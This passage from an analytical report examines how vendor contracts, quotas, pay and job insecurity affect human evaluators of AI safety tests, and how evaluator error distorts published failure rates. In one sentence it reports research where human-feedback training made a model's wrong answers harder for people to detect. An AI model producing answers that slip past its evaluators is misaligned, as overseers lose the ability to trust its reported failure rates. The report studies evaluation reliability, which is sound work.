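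Evaluators who feel bound by an NDA might have kept quiet without one. The Sama and Teleperformance workers feared losing their contracts, and GlobalLogic's raters had seen colleagues fired. To separate the effect of the NDA from the fear of losing work, a vendor could keep pay and job security the same and give half of its evaluators, chosen at random, a one-page statement of what they may report and to whom. If that group raised more problems, uncertainty about the NDA would partly explain the evaluators' silence.

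The last claim, that the client would record more failures, depends on what happens after someone speaks. A message to the client's safety team can add a failure to the count if the team investigates and includes the result. A news story usually appears after the client has published its figures. When Ed Stackhouse wrote to Congress about Bard, he warned about the time limits on testing but did not submit new test results. Such a warning could lead the client to allow more time, and evaluators would then catch more failures in later tests. Without the warning, the client's count stays the same, but readers don't learn that evaluators may have had three minutes per answer.

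## Vendors between the evaluator and the developer

The developer contracts with a vendor for a volume of ratings by a deadline and at some measured accuracy. The vendor contracts separately with the evaluators and turns those terms into daily targets. The price and deadline the developer agreed to therefore affect how carefully evaluators work, even though they may never see that contract. Evaluators who want to warn the developer about a failure usually have to go through the vendor, because they have no contract with the developer.

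### How the client's price becomes a quota

Suppose a client offers a vendor $2.50 for each of 1,000 answers and requires 95% accuracy. If evaluators earn $15 an hour, as in the earlier example, careful review costs $1,500 in wages and leaves $1,000 for managers, offices and profit, while quick review costs $500 and leaves $2,000. Both meet the accuracy requirement.

Now a competitor offers to do the job for $1.50 an answer. If the vendor matches that price and still reviews carefully, it keeps nothing after wages. If it sets a quota of 20 answers an hour, wages fall to $750 and it keeps $750, but its evaluators find 60 of the 100 failures instead of 90. The client didn't ask for a quota and may not know about it.

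A tight deadline has the same effect. If the client wants the batch within a week and the vendor has one evaluator free for 40 hours, that person has 2.4 minutes per answer.

A vendor paid by the hour does not directly earn more by working faster. But the client still has a budget and will probably compare vendors by how many answers they finish in an hour. At the Indian centers that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied, clients had to approve the hourly targets, and managers who hoped for more work had a reason to accept higher ones.

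### What gets lost on the way

The client knows why it ordered a test, who will use the model and which failures worry it most, but the evaluator may receive only a prompt, an answer and a list of rules. Clients sometimes have a good reason to withhold information. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company works with contractors but "intentionally" limits the personal information they see. These limits protect users, but whether advice about fasting is dangerous can depend on the user's age or on an eating disorder mentioned ten messages earlier.

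Ratings pass from the evaluator to the developer more easily than comments do. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, a Kenyan worker with the pseudonym Grace, who labeled data for Meta at Sama, told Arends (2026) that everything except time tracking ran on Meta's own software. In a setup like this, a client can receive each rating as soon as the evaluator enters it. The form has no field for a comment such as "the model gets worse when users write in Swahili", so somebody has to pass it on.

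At the company in Buenos Aires that Miceli and colleagues observed, an annotator's question could go through four handovers before it reached the client. If 80% of unexpected findings survive each handover, only 41% reach the client. If ten evaluators notice the same problem and report it through separate routes, at least one report will almost certainly reach the client. But if all ten report to one team leader who thinks the problem is unimportant, the client will not hear about it.

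### A new definition of a violation

Clients can also change the rules through the vendor. For example, GlobalLogic relayed Google's directive that Gemini raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

Under the guidelines GlobalLogic gave its raters in April 2025, slurs and explicit material no longer counted as safety violations if the model had only repeated them from the user.

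Google's reply that its policies on hate speech had not changed can still be true, because a client can change its rating guidelines without changing its public policy. A public policy, such as Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, describes what the model should avoid producing, while a rating guideline sets out how evaluators should score what it did produce. There is also a sensible argument for the exception, since a model that translates or summarizes an abusive message has to repeat some of it.

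The change makes earlier and later results hard to compare. Suppose 20 of the 100 failures in a batch of 1,000 answers are repeated slurs. Careful evaluators report 90 failures under the old rule and 72 under the new one, so the recorded failure rate falls from 9% to 7.2% although the model is the same. Unlike the evaluators, a reader of the results may not know that the rule changed.

### Vendors that depend on a few clients

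In the study for SOMO, Silva linked 18 vendors to Amazon and 15 each to Google and Microsoft. These add up to 48, but the study identified only 30 vendors for all five companies it covered, so many must serve more than one company. A bad habit at one vendor, such as approving fluent answers without checking them, could affect tests at several developers.

The number of people working under these contracts is even less certain. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. The estimate comes from someone who has worked with GlobalLogic's raters, not from Google.

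Vendors need their largest clients far more than those clients need any one vendor. Silva found vendors that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. TELUS has told investors that it could lose major contracts and that clients may push for lower prices as they consolidate. Appen, which once supplied raters for Bard, acknowledges that its customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities".

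Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. A year before the contract ended, US workers on it had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it was making its operations more efficient and moving the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't show that Google ended the contract because of the raise, but another vendor could easily conclude that it did and hesitate to ask a client to pay for slower reviews.

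Changing vendors causes problems for the client too. Evaluators who have learned from months of borderline cases leave with the old vendor, and their replacements may be stricter or more lenient. If the client changes vendor and model at the same time, it can't easily tell which caused a change in the failure rate.

### Bonuses for unstated targets

A vendor can pass this pressure on to its workers through bonuses. Sama and Teleperformance contracts for content moderators in Kenya, recovered by Tighanimine and colleagues, offered up to 20% of monthly gross salary for the "achievement of set targets" but did not say what the targets were. One Teleperformance worker earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $230) a month, so the full bonus would have been about $46.

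Workers said they never received their evaluation scores or an explanation of how the company calculated them. One Sama worker received a performance rating of 0 and a raise of 1,400 shillings in her annual review. Some workers met their performance targets but never received a bonus.

A bonus is unlikely to make workers more careful if they don't know whether the vendor bases it on speed, errors or both. They can protect themselves by giving fast verdicts that a reviewer will probably accept. Reporting an unusual failure is slower and more likely to cause an argument.

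Short contracts add to the pressure on evaluators because workers who need a renewal have a reason not to complain. One Teleperformance contract lasted three months. Another lasted a year and made renewal depend on "business needs/performance". At Sama, one worker had two one-year renewals, then one for a week and another for three months. Short contracts let a vendor cut staff quickly if a client leaves.

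The contracts contain little detail about the work. Teleperformance hired one man as a "customer service representative" after telling him he would only translate text, but he ended up moderating content and training new workers. The job description Sama gave one worker required knowledge of local politics and society but never used the words "content moderation". A vendor could describe model testers' jobs just as vaguely, leaving them with no written basis for refusing tasks they weren't qualified to do.

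### Sama's work for OpenAI, 2021–22

Much more is known about one early contract between a developer and a vendor. Starting in November 2021, Sama's workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

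OpenAI signed three contracts together worth about $200,000 and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said they earned $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. So the difference wasn't all profit, but the client's price is clearly a poor guide to what evaluators earn. Doubling the pay of a labeler on $1.44 an hour would have raised the price by about 12%, before taxes, if Sama had passed on the whole increase.

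The two sides also disagree about how much text each person had to read. Three workers said Sama expected 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. A worker who took no breaks would have had 2.2 to 3.6 minutes per passage by the workers' account and 7.7 minutes by Sama's. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and most people need more than four minutes to read that much. If the workers are right, they could read the long passages in full only by spending less time on the short ones.

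OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Workers could earn commission for meeting speed and accuracy targets, so on OpenAI's account Sama must have set those targets. Because Sama billed by the hour, faster work still lowered OpenAI's cost per passage. A nine-hour shift cost OpenAI $112.50, which is $1.61 per passage at 70 passages and 45 cents at 250.

OpenAI also seems to have known little about conditions at Sama. It understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty, that Sama limited their exposure to explicit material and that they could see a counselor individually. All four workers said counseling sessions were rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said management had repeatedly denied requests for individual ones. Sama disputed this and said therapists were available at any time.

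Questions about the labels could also go unanswered. In March 2022, one worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Someone may have answered elsewhere, but if not, the worker had to guess and the filter was trained on that guess.

One warning did reach a vendor's executives. In February 2022, Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a pilot separate from its text contracts. According to Sama, OpenAI sent additional instructions that referred to illegal categories after the work had started. Staff in East Africa told Sama's executives, who stopped the pilot and canceled the text contracts eight months early. OpenAI said that it had never wanted illegal material and that there had been a miscommunication.

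All four workers said managers had given them a different explanation, blaming an article that Perrigo's magazine, TIME, published on February 14 about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have mattered. Most of the roughly three dozen labelers moved to lower-paid projects, where they lost a monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs. Reporting the images was right, but the decision that followed hurt colleagues on a different project. An evaluator who has seen this happen may hesitate to report something that could end a contract.

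### Testing other companies' chatbots

Covalen, an Irish outsourcing firm, did work for Meta that was much closer to safety evaluation. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation, hundreds of contractors created accounts for invented teenagers. They sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. Many of the prompts concerned suicide, eating disorders, sex or drugs. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project, called Cannes internally, was still active in April 2026.

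An internal Covalen document described the work as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking", but some workers were much less sure of its purpose. One former contractor said colleagues feared they might be creating or storing child abuse material. Another worried that Meta was taking data from its rivals to improve its own models.

Meta called such testing a "responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it does not train its models on competitor benchmarking. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the material did not amount to soliciting abuse material or to illegal obscenity. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, said a long project using fake children's accounts is not what people usually mean by standard evaluation.

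The contractors' uncertainty could have affected the results, whatever Meta's purpose was. Someone afraid of storing illegal material might stop a conversation early or record less of a dangerous reply. Covalen could have reduced that fear by explaining what the tests were for, what legal advice the client had taken and what to do if a chatbot produced something illegal. The reporting doesn't show how much of this the contractors were told.

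The project also left out OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, the companies best placed to fix any failures. They did not know about the tests, which their terms of service forbid. A contractor who found that a rival's chatbot had given a child dangerous advice could report it to Covalen, and Covalen could tell Meta, but neither company could change the chatbot. Google said its own checks showed that Gemini responded in line with its policies. Without the recorded replies, outsiders can't tell whether the contractors found failures that Google had missed.

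On April 28, 2026, Covalen announced that around 700 jobs in Dublin, about 35% of its workforce there, were at risk. It had already announced 300 redundancies in late 2025. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) attributes the restructuring to Meta's plan to rely less on outside suppliers for content moderation. Nothing suggests that the company was punishing people who had worked on Cannes.

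Losing a job with one vendor can also make it harder to work for another. A former Covalen worker who trained Meta's AI for 14 months told the Irish Examiner, in *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*, that "cooling-off periods" in contracts stop people who have lost their jobs from working on the same company's projects for six months, even through another agency. Migrants on a general employment permit have six months to find a new job, so the restriction could last for their entire search.

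This is one anonymous worker's account, so it doesn't show how common such clauses are. Where they exist, they make losing a job worse for workers, and annoying a manager riskier. They also hurt the client, because another vendor can't immediately hire the people who already know the client's rules.

### Unqualified workers at Scale AI

A vendor may also fail to deliver the people the client has paid for. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal Scale AI documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about Bulba Experts, a program that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT.

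A former manager who oversaw the review of contributors' work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody checked that contributors had them. There were also too few reviewers to catch everyone submitting nonsense. Former contractors said many spammers got paid, and some whom Scale removed came back by disguising their location. Scale told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers".

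How much this mattered to Google depends on whether those safeguards worked. If a tenth of the ratings in a safety test come from people who pass every answer unread, and everyone else finds 90% of failures, the overall detection rate is 81%. If the vendor catches nine-tenths of the bad ratings and has careful evaluators redo them, detection rises to about 89%, and the client would hardly notice the effect of the remaining bad ratings. But a vendor that loses money whenever it rejects and replaces work has a reason to believe its filters are good enough.

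Some of Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, the company called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. A ban like this in a safety evaluation would also remove honest people who could recognize a threat in Arabic, Swahili or Urdu.

Google eventually left Scale, reportedly because of a change in Scale's ownership rather than spam. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company, and Google cut ties to keep its plans and data from Meta, according to Silva. Google had reportedly provided $150 million of Scale's revenue, about a fifth of the total. A month later, Scale announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. *Meta's $15 Billion Scale AI Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind* (Perrigo, 2025) had reported concerns that Meta might deny its rivals access to Scale's workers. Scale told SOMO that it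 remains independent. Evaluators can evidently lose a project because of who owns their vendor, even if their ratings are good.

### Why Meta left Sama

In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that Sama workers in Nairobi had watched intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses while labeling it to train AI. The workers had noticed that the footage showed people in situations they would hardly have chosen to share, which the labels were not designed to record. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

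On April 16, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of layoffs. Meta told the BBC that it had left because "they don't meet our standards", according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Kimani's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. Sama's country lead gave a blander explanation, "client programs evolve", in a statement quoted in Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026).

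Grace told Arends that Sama had blamed the newspaper story. She said Meta emptied the task queues around midnight on the day the story appeared. Managers then began looking for whoever had talked to the journalists and threatened to "deal with" them. Neither Meta nor Sama answered Arends's request for comment.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Meta may have decided that a vendor whose workers described private footage to journalists did not meet its confidentiality standards, or it may have had other complaints. Meta has not said enough publicly to settle this. More than a thousand people lost their jobs, though only some of them can have spoken to the press. This gives workers a reason to discourage each other from speaking, even if managers don't threaten them.

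In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. A vendor may shut down before an evaluator's complaint about it is resolved.

### What vendors contribute

Developers have good reasons to use vendors. A company that needs hundreds of people for a two-month test would struggle to recruit, train and manage them itself. Covalen could assemble a team large enough to send 45,000 prompts. A client can also request more workers for the next round without hiring anyone permanently.

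A vendor with several clients can also keep evaluators employed between projects. When Sama's OpenAI contract ended, it moved most of that team to other work, which a developer with no other labeling work could not have done. It is less clear how much workers gain over time. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) questions Sama's claim that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Grace earned about $230 a month before tax after more than a decade at the company, so she had evidently not seen such a rise, though one case doesn't disprove an average.

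Vendors can supply languages that a developer's own staff don't speak. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) found 17 large data-work firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. But these firms mostly serve North American and European clients, and their moderators often work with guidelines written for those markets. If a client orders tests only in English, a vendor in Nairobi won't find dangerous answers in Swahili, even if it employs hundreds of people who could spot them.

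Outsourcing firms usually have human managers who can train people and answer questions, whereas platforms tend to manage workers through software. Having managers helps with difficult safety judgments, unless they know no more about the client's intentions than the evaluators do or their own targets leave them no time to answer. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that conditions at outsourcing firms can improve when clients demand it, so labor standards in the client's contract are important.

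The most valuable benefit of using a vendor for safety testing may be its distance from the developer. A vendor's evaluator usually has no shares in the developer and didn't build the model, so a bad result is less personally disappointing. Outsiders may also know things that the developer's staff don't. Google says it may bring in external evaluators when it needs their expertise to help judge whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability.

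This independence is weaker when the vendor depends on the developer for its income. An evaluator may have nothing to lose from a high failure rate, but a manager who hopes to renew a contract worth 30% of the vendor's revenue might worry about the client's reaction. That reaction is hard to predict because a developer that wants to fix its model needs to know about failures, while one about to launch may prefer to see few of them. A client could make reporting failures less risky for the vendor by agreeing on the contract's price and length before testing starts and promising not to end it early because of the results, but it would still decide which vendor to hire for the next model.

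## What evaluator error does to a published failure rate

Pay, timers, forms and vendors affect a safety result mainly by changing the evaluators' detection and false-alarm rates. Readers who know both rates can estimate how far a published failure rate is from the true one. Without them, readers can't tell whether the published rate is too low or too high, or whether published rates rank two models in the right order.

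### From the reported rate to the true rate

A reported failure rate includes the real failures that evaluators catch and the acceptable answers that they flag by mistake:

reported rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are failures. A careful evaluator who detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable answers reports a failure rate of 10.8% (9% + 1.8%). A quick evaluator who detects 50% of the failures and wrongly flags the same share of acceptable answers reports 6.8%.

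Evaluator errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. If only 1% of answers are failures, the careful evaluator reports about 2.9%. Almost all the answers are acceptable, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false reports than correct ones.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It comes from solving the formula above for the true rate:

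true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The numerator removes false alarms, and the denominator scales up the remainder to account for missed failures. For the quick evaluator, the formula gives (6.8 − 2) / (50 − 2), or 10%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to automated judges.

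The two error rates have to describe the whole procedure that produced the published figure. If the client takes a majority vote or has its staff review the flags, it needs the error rates of the final verdicts, not those of a single evaluator. The error rates and the failure rate also have to use the same unit. For example, a detection rate for whole conversations can't correct a failure rate for single answers.

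### When the correction becomes unstable

Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave false alarms for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of the false-alarm rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

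When failures are rare in a safety test, the uncertainty in the evaluators' false-alarm rate can be larger than the failure rate itself. If a client measures a 2% false-alarm rate on 100 answers known to be acceptable, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, which is more than a 2% failure rate. With 1,000 such answers, the margin is still about 0.9 points.

A client can estimate both error rates from hidden check questions, but correcting the failure rate requires a different mix of checks from catching careless evaluators. Under Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, if the true failure rate is 2% and evaluators are careful, the correction is most precise when about 96% of the expert labels are used on acceptable answers. Catching careless evaluators requires many more known failures among the checks.

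The correction also becomes unstable when evaluators are only slightly more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable answer. The denominator, which is the difference between the two flag rates, is then small, so a small error in the numerator has a large effect on the result. Halving the difference roughly doubles the margin of error. If the rates are equal, the flags contain no information about which answers are failures, and the formula divides by zero.

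Correcting for evaluator error can produce a negative failure rate, which is impossible. This happens, for example, if evaluators flag 1% of answers but are thought to have a 2% false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which corrects the output of an automated classifier with a 3.2% false-alarm rate, sets the estimate to zero whenever the reported rate is below 3.2%. A client should also treat a negative estimate as a warning. It may be due to chance, but evaluators may have been more reluctant to flag answers in the real test than when the client measured their error rates.

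### How a worse model can look safer

Suppose careful evaluators review Model A and hurried ones review Model B. Nobody raises a false alarm.

| Model | True failure rate | Detection rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| B | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |

Model B looks safer although it fails one and a half times as often. The ranking would reverse even if the detection rates were somewhat closer. Model A's true failure rate is two-thirds of Model B's, so B looks safer whenever its evaluators' detection rate is less than two-thirds of the rate for A, which here means below 60%. In the earlier example, a quota of 20 answers an hour lowered a careful evaluator's detection rate from 90% to 60%.

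Testing more answers would only make the wrong ranking more convincing. With 1,000 answers per model, evaluators would report about 18 failures for A and 15 for B, and a cautious reader would attribute the difference to chance. With 100,000 answers per model, the counts would be about 1,800 and 1,500, and a standard statistical test would strongly favor B. The test accounts for chance in which answers the client sampled, but not for failures that evaluators missed.

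Dividing each figure by its own detection rate restores the right order, with 2% for Model A (1.8% / 0.9) and 3% for Model B (1.5% / 0.5). But if the client measures detection only among Model A's evaluators and uses that 90% for both models, it estimates 2% for A and 1.7% for B, which is still the wrong order.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with automated judges, even when the same judge graded both models being compared. The models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered questions from a standard test. In biology, one judge's detection rate for wrong answers exceeded its false-alarm rate by 38 points when it graded Qwen, but by only 9 points when it graded Gemma. The 9-point difference could have been due to chance. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could produce a confident estimate that favored the wrong model. In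 simulations where the judge's quality differed enough between the models, this shared correction was less accurate than no correction.

### What "no failures in 300 tests" means

A test that finds no failures does not show that the true failure rate is zero. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding nothing. If evaluators raise no false alarms, the chance that they report nothing in 300 tests is

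(1 − true rate × detection rate)³⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when the true rate multiplied by the detection rate is about 1%. The upper limit on the true rate therefore depends on how many failures evaluators catch:

| Detection rate | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |

With a detection rate of 50%, the client would need about 600 tests without a reported failure to support an upper limit of 1%.

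A detection rate of 20% is plausible for an automated judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents carrying out transactions and recognized only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one batch it reported no defects, although human review confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help with such a batch, because it turns a reported rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less.

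Evaluators with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about six of 300 acceptable answers, and the chance that they would flag none is only about 0.2%. A result of zero therefore probably means that the evaluators are very reluctant to flag answers, or that someone removed their flags before publication. Very reluctant evaluators may also pass real failures, so the client should check their detection rate before relying on the result.

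The upper limits in the table assume that every failure has the same chance of being caught. If none of the evaluators knows that ginkgo is the wrong treatment for a movement disorder, their detection rate for that mistake is zero. However many tests they run, their results can't set an upper limit on how often the model makes that mistake.

### When the errors cancel out

Comparisons between models can be reliable even if evaluators make many mistakes. If the detection and false-alarm rates are the same for both models, then

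difference in reported rates = difference in true rates × (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

As long as evaluators are more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable answer, the reported difference between two models is too small, but the model that fails more often still has the higher reported rate. If the hurried evaluators had reviewed both Model A and Model B, they would have reported 1.0% and 1.5%. Both figures are half the true rate, so B correctly appears to fail 1.5 times as often as A. If the evaluators had also wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable answers, they would have reported about 3.0% and 3.4%. B's rate would still be higher, but only by about 16%, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both figures.

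Evaluator errors cancel out in a comparison of two models only if the same evaluators assess both under the same terms and the models' failures are equally easy to notice. A new vendor may have stricter or more lenient evaluators. If a new timer lowers the share of failures that evaluators detect from 90% to 60%, the true failure rate can rise by half without changing the reported rate.

Subtler failures are harder for the client to correct for, because the same evaluators, working under the same contract, can catch a smaller share of them. In one version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, training a model on human feedback cut the share of its wrong answers that people caught from 59% to 35%. If 10% of the answers were wrong both times, the reported failure rate would fall by about 40%, from 5.9% to 3.5%, even though the model was no more accurate. Models often do improve, but if developers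 fix the obvious failures first, the remaining ones are harder to catch and the published rates exaggerate the improvement.

False alarms can also make a model seem to get worse. Google DeepMind reported a 1.17-point deterioration on its main text safety test, but the true change could be larger or smaller. If the automated judge's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 80 points for both the old and new models, the true change would be about 1.5 points. However, staff found few egregious failures among the flagged responses, and if the new model's style triggered more false alarms, a rise of about 1.2 points in the false-alarm rate could explain the whole change.

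### What researchers disclose about annotators

Readers can apply these formulas only if someone publishes the error rates, or enough about the work to estimate them reasonably well. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the lack of suitable information about error rates may be the largest barrier to using the correction in epidemiology. Academic research on language models often leaves out basic facts about the people who provided the labels.

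In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 natural language processing papers, published from 2018 to 2025 in major conferences and a journal. They extracted the details with a language model, which matched human consensus labels 79.9% of the time on a separate set of 72 tasks, about as often as two people matched each other.

| Detail | Share of tasks, 2018–2021 | Share of tasks, 2022–2025 |
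|---|---|---|
| How researchers recruited annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| How researchers resolved disagreements | 22.6% | 24.4% |

Reporting of pay has clearly improved, but reporting of how researchers resolve disagreements has hardly changed. Some papers that gave no method averaged the ratings or kept them all, so they may not have needed one. The pay figure is also inflated because it counts papers that reported unpaid work, including those whose authors did the labeling themselves.

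Over the whole period, papers described the annotators' level of expertise for only about 47% of tasks. The figure rises to 86.5% with the roughly 40% of tasks that the language model classified as needing no special expertise. Papers mentioned training for 18.7% of tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%.

The study found that papers that used people to evaluate a model reported less about them than papers that used people to create a dataset. This is a problem for readers of safety results, who need to know how well the evaluators worked. The study did not record whether papers stated a time limit or confidentiality terms.

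Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers that mentioned annotation or human evaluation in the title or abstract, so reporting in the field as a whole may be worse. They caution that a missing detail doesn't mean the researchers neglected that part of the work. Companies' safety reports may give more or less detail than academic papers. Since 2022, a checklist for these conferences has asked authors about their annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting when it was introduced.

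### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers on how many of 100 kinds of information they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also made some criteria stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

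One indicator measures whether a developer discloses how its data workers are paid, where they are and what labor protections they have. It covers people who produce training data, not those who test the finished model. IBM met this indicator and every other one on the resources used to build a model. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero in the entire data acquisition category. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's entry for this indicator as "Not disclosed", and the company also scored zero for disclosing the instructions it gives data workers.

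The index covers safety evaluators in less detail. Five of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks. Only four published the results of a risk evaluation when they released the model, and only IBM released enough code and prompts for others to repeat one. None of the 100 indicators covers safety evaluators' pay or time limits, so a company could get a perfect score without revealing that its evaluators had three minutes per answer.

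Wan and colleagues assessed models that were current in May 2025, and developers may disclose more now. The 2026 cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, give some details of outside testers, expert panels and staff reviews. To estimate a true failure rate from any of the tests they describe, a reader would also need the error rates of the people or automated judges who graded the answers.

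### The facts a reader needs

A developer could make a human safety result much easier to judge by publishing a few facts:

- how many answers evaluators judged, how the developer chose them, and how many failures evaluators reported before and after any review
- the detection and false-alarm rates for each type of harm, and how many known failures and acceptable answers they are based on
- which vendor supplied the evaluators, and what relevant qualifications they had
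- how the evaluators were paid, how long they had for each answer, and how many answers they skipped
- how often evaluators disagreed, and how the developer settled on one verdict
- which of these things changed since the previous model's test.

Evaluators' error rates are the most important thing to report, because they measure accuracy directly, while pay and time limits are only indirect evidence of it. But readers still need to know the contract terms, because a detection rate measured with easy checks will be too high, and a three-minute limit on medical answers would be a good reason to doubt that rate.

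An agreement score can't replace the error rates because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, evaluators can share a misunderstanding. Developers that publish agreement scores should at least follow James's advice to include confidence intervals and report how common each label was.

A developer can publish these facts without revealing dangerous prompts or details of an unreleased model. If a contract prevents it from naming the vendor, it can still say that an outsourcing firm employed the evaluators and paid them by the hour. It can also publish the error rates while keeping the hidden checks private, so that evaluators can't memorize them.

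Suppose a developer states that evaluators flagged 24 of 1,200 answers (2.0%) as failures. It also states that they caught 96 of 150 known failures, a detection rate of 64%, and wrongly flagged five of 1,000 acceptable answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A reader can then estimate a true failure rate of about 2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9% to 3.8%. If another model's reported rate is 1.5% but its developer publishes no evaluator error rates, the reader has no good reason to think that model is safer.

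## Contracts designed to get failures reported

Publishing error rates lets readers correct a reported failure rate, but a client can also change the contract so that evaluators report more failures in the first place. The best evidence that this can work comes from an experiment on factory pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose, paid and checked the inspectors.

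### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to send the state regulator an audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, some auditors probably did not take all the readings.

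The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

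Near the end of the second year, the colleges remeasured pollution at plants in both groups. The table gives approximate shares, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| System | Readings over the legal limit when remeasured | Readings over the limit in auditors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 44% | 16% |
| Random assignment, central pay, rechecks | 39% | 33% |

Auditors chosen by the plants reported about a third as many violations as the colleges found. Under the new system, auditors reported about 85% as many, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

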